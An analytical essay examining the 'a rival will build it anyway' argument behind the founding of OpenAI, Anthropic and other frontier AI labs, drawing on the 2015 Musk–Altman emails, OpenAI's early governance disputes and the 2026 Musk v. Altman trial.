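# The "a rival will build it anyway" argument in the founding of frontier AI labs

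## The argument and the labs that have used it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing artificial intelligence (AI), and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", and in December he and Altman launched OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Tech Emails lists it under that case, and the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprint the exchange.

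Altman's few lines are the shortest recorded form of the rival-will-build-it argument, which the founders of several leading AI companies have used. The argument is that a dangerous technology is coming anyway, so a more careful builder does good by building it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the front than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. They call this "a calculated bet".

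A month later, Altman told Musk that the mission would be to create "the first general AI". This is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it in economic terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anthropic's writers tend to prefer "powerful AI" or "transformative AI", by which they mean something similar.

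### Five premises and a conclusion

Altman's email moves from two short claims to a proposal. The step looks natural, but it takes more than two claims to support it. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. *Inevitability premise:* someone will build powerful AI whether or not this lab takes part. "Sooner or later" is not enough here. The founder has to show that AI would arrive about as soon without the new lab, because a delay of ten years would give everyone ten more years to learn how to make it safe.
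2. *Worse-rival premise:* whoever would otherwise lead would handle the technology worse. This calls for a comparison between two developers, and the founder has to make it before the new lab has any record to compare.
3. *Leverage premise:* a lab at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models of the day, can improve the outcome in ways an outsider cannot. The founder has to say what a place at the front buys that university research or lobbying for regulation would not.
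4. *Staying-different premise:* the new lab will remain more careful than its rivals under competitive pressure. Good intentions at the start do not settle this. Something has to keep the lab careful once it has investors to satisfy and competitors close behind.
5. *Net-effect premise:* the lab's entry removes more danger than it adds by speeding up the race. The founder has to strike a balance between two quantities, neither of which anyone can measure directly.

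Conclusion: the more careful builder does good by building the technology too.

In his email, Altman stated outright the premises that AI was inevitable and that a rival would be worse. The nonprofit was meant to keep his lab different, and in wanting to get there "first" he assumed that being first would bring some leverage. He did not discuss the net effect, including whether a second Manhattan Project might speed up the first.

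Later documents fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's charter states the leverage premise, that the organisation has to be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) addresses the net effect, describing a difficult trade-off between staying close enough to the frontier to do useful safety research and speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. A founder only has to show that one lab staying out would change little. That could be true of each lab individually even if all of them staying out together would change a great deal.

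A little arithmetic helps to see how the premises hang together. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is *R* if the rival leads and *C* if the careful lab leads, and that by entering the field the careful lab gets a chance *q* of leading. Let *b* stand for the risk it removes in other ways, for example through safety research that the rival adopts, and *s* for the risk it adds by making everybody hurry. Entry makes the world safer only if

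*q* × (*R* − *C*) + *b* > *s*

In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the rival leads and 10% if the careful lab leads. The careful lab has a one in four chance of leading, and its research lowers the risk by one further percentage point. Its entry then removes 3.5 points of risk. If its entry also makes development more hurried, and that adds four points, the careful lab has raised the overall risk even though it was twice as careful as its rival.

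The worse-rival premise is that *R* is larger than *C* at the start, and the staying-different premise is that it remains larger. The leverage premise concerns *q* and *b*, and the net-effect premise is the inequality itself. The formula also assumes inevitability, meaning that the rival would have built powerful AI in any case. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If there had been only an even chance of anyone building powerful AI without the new lab, staying out would have meant a 10% risk, and an entry that made building certain would have roughly doubled it.

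### Two claims it resembles

People often confuse the argument with a simpler one, that building AI is good in itself. If Google had given up on AI in 2015 and nobody else was close, someone who thinks AI is good in itself would still want to build it quickly, while someone relying on the rival-will-build-it argument would lose their reason to start. Anthropic's founders were not treating AI as simply good when they wrote in 2023 that they might prefer progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but that they had to prepare for the outcomes they anticipated rather than the ones they hoped for.

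Founders hold both views at once, which is one reason people confuse them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) looks forward to "widespread flourishing", then warns that the outcome is not guaranteed and immediately turns to the question of who will hold power. The hope for flourishing, even if it is well founded, does not support any of the five premises, because a rival's AI could cure diseases too.

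The other claim is the old excuse that one person's contribution makes no difference. An engineer who takes a job in an arms factory may reason that someone else would otherwise take it and the factory would produce the same weapons. The purpose of this reasoning is to escape responsibility.

The founders of the AI labs reasoned that AI would arrive whether or not they built it, but that a small group of the right people could change how it turned out. Musk plainly expected OpenAI to make such a difference. On the day of its launch, he told its first staff that other organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that with the most talented people and the right direction "OpenAI will prevail".

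The more a founder relies on the leverage premise, the harder the net-effect premise is to defend, because a lab with enough influence to change how AI turns out probably has enough to change how soon it comes. A founder can reply that the two effects differ in size. Perhaps rivals were already going as fast as they could, so one more competitor could add little to their speed but much to their caution. That may be true in a given case, but it needs its own evidence, and evidence of the lab's importance will tend to count against it.

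### Frontier labs and the race between them

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later modifications as well as the initial training. The law classes frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million as "large".

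Such a line measures the computation spent on a model, not how capable the model turns out to be. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses another measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, before the second stage teaches it to write code or answer questions helpfully. A lower loss means better compression. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published their curves, and both show the loss falling over time.

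The rival-will-build-it argument relies on the relative sense of "frontier", because its leverage premise concerns a lab's position among its rivals. No amount of computation secures that position permanently. A lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to advance about as fast as the frontier does, whatever speed its founders would have chosen without rivals.

In an AI race, each developer hurries for fear that another will get there first, leaving less time to make the technology safe. OpenAI's charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Anthropic's 2023 statement raises much the same worry, that competition could push companies or countries into deploying systems nobody has good grounds to trust. Ordinary commercial rivalry can also lead to shoddy products, but the damage falls mostly on the firm and its customers. These founders believe an AI race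 could also harm people who never bought anything from either competitor.

The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, makes being second look even worse. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. If that goes far enough, the leading lab could use its best model to help build the next one, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

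This makes it less strange that people who feared the technology wanted to build it. Within two weeks of his email to Musk, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). Askell and colleagues admit that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position", developing what its own people think may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. But fear is a reason to stay out only if staying out would help. Someone who accepts the inevitability premise thinks it would not, so fear becomes a reason to care a great deal about who builds AI. Someone who expected AI to be harmless would have had little reason, beyond business, to mind Google building it first.

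Altman went on to say at the conference that, in the meantime, "there'll be great companies". A frightened founder who follows the argument does what an ambitious one would do anyway, so the founding of a lab doesn't show which motive was at work, and both may have been. The argument's premises have to be judged on other evidence.

### Who started a lab against whom

| Year | Lab | Founders | Rival |
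|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman | No particular lab |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Google, the owner of DeepMind |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | OpenAI |
| 2023 | xAI | Musk and others | OpenAI |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | No single lab; companies under commercial pressure |

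DeepMind is listed first because it was the first rival. Google bought it in 2014, and Tom's Hardware considers DeepMind's success probably one of the major reasons for the founding of OpenAI. Anthropic's constitution refers only to developers less focused on safety, without naming one. But Dario Amodei had been a researcher at OpenAI, where, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), he was among those responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT. xAI's rivalry with OpenAI was open. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and that they were racing each other to build a superintelligent version for that reason.

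OpenAI appears in the table first as the careful newcomer and then, six years later, as the rival. Both judgements could be right if OpenAI stayed more careful than Google and Anthropic was more careful still. Otherwise, either OpenAI did not stay different from Google, or Anthropic's founders were wrong to think they had left a worse rival behind.

Critics of the labs make the broader charge that each lab founded this way gave the others another competitor and so sped up the race it was meant to moderate. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) grants that the company's founding premise was sincere but concludes that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race".

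## How OpenAI's founders justified a rival to Google

Google had bought DeepMind, a London lab, the year before Altman wrote that someone other than Google should build AI first. Readly's *The control key* (2023) recounts that Musk met Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head and one of its founders, at a conference in 2012, and that Hassabis went to see Musk's rocket factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis, whose lab Musk came to fear most, told him to add artificial intelligence to his list of threats.

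### DeepMind, Google and Larry Page

Hassabis himself hoped to make AI safely by gathering the best developers into one team, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. A single project is attractive because it has no rival to race against. People sometimes compared his plan to the Manhattan Project, a comparison Altman later used for a competing lab.

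But DeepMind was running short of money, and by 2014 Hassabis was ready to sell. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the lab. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, reports that Musk had urged him not to accept Google's offer, telling him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive.

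Musk has often described his quarrel with Page, and he did so again under oath on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was "an open-source nonprofit".

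Page's side is known publicly mostly from other people's recollections. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page made a passionate case for digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* relays the passage from a *Wall Street Journal* essay). Tegmark was not a neutral observer, since Musk had funded the institute he co-founded. Still, he presents Page as having a reasoned position, that a mind's worth does not depend on what it is made of. Someone with that view could still be careful about how AI gets built, but would have less reason than Musk to support precautions meant only to keep humans in charge.

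Musk's testimony is difficult to reconcile with one reported date for the quarrel. International Business Times UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, following *The New York Times*, places it at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Musk turned 44 on 28 June. By then Altman had proposed the lab, and on 24 June Musk had replied "Agree on all" to a plan for its mission and governance. Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which fits Musk's story better, and Musk and Page clashed over AI more than once. Either way, the quarrel can explain only why Musk joined, because Altman had begun thinking about a lab on his own.

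The quarrel is limited evidence for the worse-rival premise, because it reveals something about Google's co-founder but rather little about the people doing the research. DeepMind's leaders had pressed Google to accept an ethics and safety board, and Mustafa Suleyman, another of the lab's founders, was the keenest. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of that board at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard "to double-cross him". If that is fair, Musk had some access to the rival's safety discussions and gave it up for a lab of his own. A founder who relies on the leverage premise ought to explain why the lab was worth more than the access.

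Musk was also suspicious of Hassabis personally. According to AIChief, Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, testified that at an AI dinner with Altman and Musk, the first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk also wrote that a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding had been "extremely alarming". He called Hassabis an evil genius, on the weak evidence that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

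A stronger version of the worry would be that Hassabis's intentions no longer mattered much, because he had sold the lab to Google, which answered to shareholders and could overrule him. That is a serious reason to distrust a developer, but it applies to any lab that needs a rich backer.

### The emails of 2015

On 25 May, Altman gave Musk no reason for thinking that AI could not be stopped or for preferring a developer other than Google. He may have thought both points obvious to Musk, who had publicly called AI the biggest existential threat. But Altman asked only whether anyone could stop AI, and the inevitability premise depends on whether anyone could delay it.

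He did give a reason to think a new lab could succeed. He believed they could recruit many of the "top ~50" researchers. If about fifty people were doing most of the important work, a newcomer could reach the frontier by hiring them, without Google's revenue. This supports the leverage premise, but it slightly weakens the inevitability premise, because a field that depends on so few people is easier to slow down.

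A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would use the first general AI for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would earn a salary and shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build".

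Here Altman did more than assert that the new lab would stay different from its rivals. He saw that researchers who profit from a system have a motive to release it too early, and he proposed to remove that motive. His proposal didn't address the lab's own need for money, which led the founders to discuss a for-profit company within two years.

In the same email, Altman also discussed regulation. He had in mind a public letter on the subject but thought it best "to wait for this to get going" before releasing it. He could then introduce it by writing that, now that they were building AI, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk agreed to this along with everything else. There is a case for that order, since lawmakers may listen more closely to people who build the technology. But it meant that regulation, the only alternative to building AI mentioned in these emails,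 had to wait until the building had started.

That summer Altman held a dinner in Menlo Park with Musk and some of the people he hoped to recruit. The guests included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Brockman wrote in *My path to OpenAI* that the conversation centred on what kind of organisation could best ensure that AI was beneficial. He wrote that it had to be a nonprofit, with no competing incentives to dilute its mission, and that it had to be at the cutting edge of research. In support of the second requirement, he quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that "the best way to predict the future is to invent it". The diners then asked whether anyone could create such a lab from scratch, and concluded that it was "not obviously impossible".

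In his account, Brockman doesn't discuss whether the world would be better off with another lab. The question may have come up elsewhere, since Altman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that there were many dinners about AI that year and that people have mythologised this one.

By November the founders were drafting legal documents. On the 20th Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Like the arrangements for pay, this rule was an attempt to keep the lab different, but it was more demanding because it would apply just when a release looked most valuable. It depended on the board, whose first three members were to be Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to follow.

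Two days later Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" in order "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook was spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

Musk was worried about *q*, the careful lab's chance of leading in the earlier inequality. A lab with no chance of leading could do good only through its research and influence. But researchers join a lab partly because they expect it to succeed, so announcing a large enough sum might help it succeed. The sum was much less reliable as a spending plan. The founders announced in December that backers had committed $1 billion, but said they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it over the next few years. Musk put in $38 million during the lab's early years, according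 to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman wrote that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He added that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference, and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering, and asked whether Sutskever, then at Google, had given a firm yes, which he had. Altman reported that the new staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "'do the right thing' on their side".

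These messages are second-hand evidence about DeepMind, but they are good evidence about OpenAI. The founders believed that their rival took them seriously before they had published any results, which counts in favour of the leverage premise. The messages also show the lab's first effect on the field, a bidding war for the people who could build AI. A researcher who changes labs doesn't add to the total number working on AI, but higher pay draws new people in, and a rival that has lost staff will look for replacements. Nobody in the released emails of 2015 considered whether this would make Google go faster. The emails contain neither the net-effect premise nor any support for it.

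### The public version

The public announcement did not mention Google. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Most of the private argument appears in the text in a politer form. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They added that "when it does", it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above "its own self-interest". The phrase "when it does" expresses the inevitability premise. The need for such an institution implies that the existing ones were inadequate, and "leading" expresses the idea of leverage.

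The founders had practical reasons for leaving Google out. Brockman had told Musk in November that the message should appeal to the research community and he wanted them "to enter the field as a neutral group". He hoped to shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Announcing that Google must not win would have made it hard to recruit from Google's labs or collaborate with them.

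The language about power also became milder. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted an opening that said OpenAI would ensure that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". Altman's revision said AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published text said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without mentioning a few who might otherwise control it.

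Sources from the launch differ on whether OpenAI's announcement included the word "safely". The press release reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same wording a day later. The day after that, SiliconANGLE (2015) quoted the sentence without "safely", as it now appears on OpenAI's website. The word matters because it allows the lab to hold something back, but both wordings were in circulation within two days, so the difference is poor evidence that OpenAI later abandoned a promise.

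The founders meant to be able to withhold some of their work. Altman's June plan included an ongoing discussion about what to open-source and what not to, and his November bylaws gave the board a veto. In public, the founders promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage researchers to publish, but they did not mention the veto.

### Why many holders seemed safer than one

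Musk later described OpenAI as a "counterweight to Google" in a 2023 tweet (Fortune, 2023). A counterweight here is a lab founded to stop one rival from controlling advanced AI alone. The idea adds a worry about concentrated power to the rival-will-build-it argument. Someone with that worry might want a counterweight even to a well-behaved Google.

In a September 2016 interview with Altman, published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, Musk said that if one company or a small group controlled advanced AI, its members might use it badly, or an "evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency might steal it. He was less worried that AI would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". He called spreading the technology out "the best of the available alternatives" he could think of and invited others to find a better one. In March of that year, Brockman had given Musk another reason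 to spread it out, saying that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check".

This is the old case for dividing power, and it is a good one when the danger is deliberate misuse by someone others can resist. It works less well against accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer of powerful AI independently has a 5% chance of making a mistake that harms everyone. The chance that at least one of them makes such a mistake rises from 5% with one developer to about 23% with five, and the others cannot undo it. The effect on theft is less clear, because a thief gains less from stealing what others already have but has more places to steal it from.

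Hassabis and Musk both feared AI but drew opposite conclusions about how many groups should build it. A single careful project looks best if the main danger is haste or error, but a second project looks better if the main danger is what the first project's owner will do with the result. OpenAI's founders were concerned with both dangers, as the veto over releases shows, but their reason for having a second lab addresses only the danger from the owner.

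The plan was also somewhat unclear about what OpenAI would distribute. Altman wanted OpenAI to create the *first* general AI, at which point one lab would hold the technology and five people would settle the hard questions about its use. Everyone else would benefit because those five chose to share it. The plan would therefore have distributed the uses of AI, which Google could also have done. To keep any single group from holding the power, OpenAI would have had to give away the means of building AI, and in January 2016 a correspondent was already warning Musk that doing so might increase the danger. Altman testified in 2026 that he and his co-founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", a standard his 2015 plan met only by leaving the decisions to five people.

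### Was AI coming anyway?

The founders did not claim in 2015 to know that AGI was close. In the launch text, Brockman and Sutskever called existing systems "impressive but narrow" and recalled how often the field had surprised people. Solving chess had taught researchers much less about general intelligence than they had hoped. Deep learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following rules written by hand, had then produced excellent results in recognising images and speech. Those results were a reason to expect further progress, but not much of a reason to think that human-level AI would arrive on the same date whatever any one group did.

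Musk testified that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, and that there was "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman that could reshape* (2026). This supports the premise that the rival would be worse, but weakens the premise that someone would inevitably build AGI. If only Google could build it, its arrival depended on one company with identifiable managers, under one country's laws, so anyone who wanted to delay it knew where to apply pressure.

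Google may have had more competitors than Musk remembered. Facebook was also spending heavily, and Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that an academic lab had until recently been able to compete with Google, because nobody could yet use a large cluster of computers to speed up a single experiment. If so, many groups could have made progress without Google, which makes it more plausible that someone would have built AI anyway. But then keeping Google from being first achieves less, since the next lab may be no better. The founders could reply that many groups would eventually build AI, but that Google would do it soonest. That position is consistent, and perhaps they held it, but it leaves open how much later the others would have succeeded, and therefore how much time a policy of delay would have gained.

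Brockman unintentionally gave further evidence against the claim that human-level AI was inevitable. He was convinced that Altman was the right partner because very few people at the time would have "the audacity to explicitly try building human-level AI". If very few people were trying, another well-funded attempt would substantially increase the total effort.

Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, made the general objection in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought, often because they pictured a worldwide halt and judged that impossible. Slowing down covers many smaller measures, and societies have often held back technologies that somebody badly wanted. Grace's examples include human cloning, certain recombinant DNA experiments, which biologists themselves suspended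 in the 1970s, and trials of a strep A vaccine, which American regulators blocked for decades although the disease killed hundreds of thousands of people a year. She also questioned the logic of racing, since there is no benefit in being first to build a technology that is likely to kill its builders along with everyone else.

Her objection fits Altman's May email closely, since he asked whether AI could be stopped, answered no, and went straight on to building it. The founders' defenders can reply that cloning and vaccine trials are specific procedures that a regulator can recognise and forbid, whereas deep learning in 2015 was a general method, described in public papers and already earning money in products such as translation. No agency had authority over it, and few politicians thought about AGI at all. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports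 Musk's claim that he took his fears to President Obama in 2015, so he may have learned how little could be done that way.

A second reply is that American labs could not slow down while China pressed ahead. *The Infinity Machine* contains a version of this argument. The LessWrong reviewer was unpersuaded, pointing out that states more hostile to each other than America and China have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons. The argument is also weak as a defence of the founders, because the released emails from 2015 do not mention China. China comes up in the emails that OpenAI (2024) published from July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news article about Beijing's plans for AI.

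The first reply is the better one, and it probably rules out a ban as something Altman and Musk could have obtained. It gives weaker support to the claim that nothing could have slowed AI, because they could have declined to start another lab without needing a regulator or a treaty. To justify starting one, they needed reason to think that holding back would make little difference to when AI arrived. That was hard to believe if they also expected to hire many of the fifty best people in the field.

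### How far to trust the record

These emails are public because Musk sued in 2024. Many were released through the case, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. Each side chose what to release with a court and an audience in mind. For instance, OpenAI's December 2024 collection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, begins with his remark of 20 November 2015 that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". OpenAI's summary omits his next sentence, where he explained that paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock would muddy their incentives. That sentence, which appears in the full email further down, makes him seem less interested in profit.

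The texts of the emails appear reliable. The court's copy of the 24 June email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, hides the names of the three other people Altman proposed for the governing group, but otherwise matches the compiled version down to the misspelling "safefy". A more important limitation is that the emails don't record everything the founders discussed. Brockman's November email refers to a telephone call, and the founders also talked at dinners. Somebody may have argued for slowing down in one of those conversations, even though no such argument appears in the emails.

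The 2026 testimony should be read with more caution, because by then Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was asking for damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from its board. He told the court that AI would end up "killing us all" unless people out for profit were denied control of it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, also had an interest when he told jurors that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google. The emails aren't enough to tell which of them was right, since a man who sincerely feared Google's control of AI would also have wanted very much to beat Google.

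On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Because the case was decided on timing, the court made no finding about what the founders had promised in 2015 or why they wanted a rival to Google. The best evidence on both is still what they wrote at the time, before any of them had a stake in the lawsuit.

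## What being a counterweight required of OpenAI

The nonprofit that Altman and Musk launched in December 2015 differed from Google in two ways that an outsider could check. It had no investors to repay, and its researchers had no financial stake in the systems they built. By the end of 2019 it had set up a company with investors, given employees a stake in that company and partnered with Microsoft. Its leaders justified almost every step by pointing to DeepMind or Google. Their reasoning was usually sensible, which makes OpenAI a good test of the premise that a lab founded to counter a rival will stay different from it. A lab can be a counterweight only if it is nearly as strong as its rival, and OpenAI gave up much of what had set it apart to become that strong.

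### Pay and computing power

In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how much to offer new recruits. OpenAI had first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year, then added $100,000 the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers. By Brockman's figures, in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, big companies still paid far more. Facebook was paying one researcher he wanted $800,000 a year, and Google was paying another, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Musk told Brockman to offer more. Without the best people in the world, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days later Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to Tech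 Emails.

The stock on offer was still in other companies, so higher pay did not in itself make OpenAI less careful. But Musk had said he would accept "whatever it takes", so Google and Facebook would in effect set OpenAI's costs, and both could pay out of profits.

At that point Sutskever still thought talent would be nearly enough. He told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of "top people". By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that to compete, a lab now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI systems, and he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow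 exponentially, though he believed AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware.

Some of what Sutskever asked for went beyond matching OpenAI's rivals. He wrote that July that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results each year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". One chip design would put it on "almost equal footing with Google on compute", and exclusive access to another, from the start-up Cerebras, would put it "far ahead of the competition". A counterweight needs only equal footing, and a lab far ahead of everyone else would hold the unchecked position that OpenAI's founders had feared Google would reach.

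OpenAI had already seen that cheap computing could come with conditions. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, if it helped promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Within days Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave the deal at any time. OpenAI could hold out for these terms because it didn't yet need much computing.

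### The nonprofit becomes a handicap

Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit form before Sutskever's requests. In a 2016 message to a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he worried about how quickly DeepMind was advancing and wrote that choosing the nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". According to Chaedrol (2026), OpenAI's lawyer produced the message at the 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman*. The News International's *The email that can sink Musk's case against OpenAI* dates it to December, a year after OpenAI's launch.

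This was awkward for Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning the nonprofit form. It also casts doubt on the premise that OpenAI would stay different from its rivals. The founders had chosen a nonprofit so that money would not pull the lab off course, and a year later Musk was judging that choice by whether it let them keep pace with DeepMind. By that standard, any precaution that takes time will look like a mistake whenever the rival is moving quickly.

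According to Brockman's account of a July 2017 meeting, Musk said that the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later, Musk forwarded the article about China's plans as perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a timetable: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project at an unspecified date. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night, according to OpenAI, Musk called the result "the triggering event" for the next step.

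The sums had grown by then. Brockman and Sutskever thought a data centre alone would cost $100 million. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with the lab, judged a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy them.

### The dispute over control

The founders now had to decide who would own the new company. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the equity and to be chief executive. He wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", although this would "change quickly". He imagined a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company for the new venture.

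Sutskever and Brockman nearly agreed. They had proposed a split that gave Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%, according to Local News Matters. Then, on 20 September, they sent Musk and Altman a letter headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they badly wanted to work with Musk but had been careless about what his control would mean for the world. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, yet he had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared that he would keep it as the company approached AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They doubted that threatening to resign would restrain him, because by then the company would matter more than any individual.

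They then reminded Musk why OpenAI existed. He worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so did they. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could choose a different one.

Musk's argument for OpenAI applied to him as much as to Hassabis. His case against Google rested on the chance that its people might misuse sole control of advanced AI, and it didn't require proof that they meant harm. If that was a good reason to start a rival to Google, it was an equally good reason to refuse Musk a controlling stake in OpenAI. He could have answered that he was more trustworthy than Hassabis, but a counterweight is supposed to make it unnecessary to judge who can be trusted with sole control.

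In Musk's defense, his control was to be temporary, and he said he had been burned in the past by not having it, as OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports. A founder with firm control can also protect a company's mission from its investors. But the terms relied on Musk to give up power when it would be most valuable, and the letter was right that present intentions are a weak guarantee that he would.

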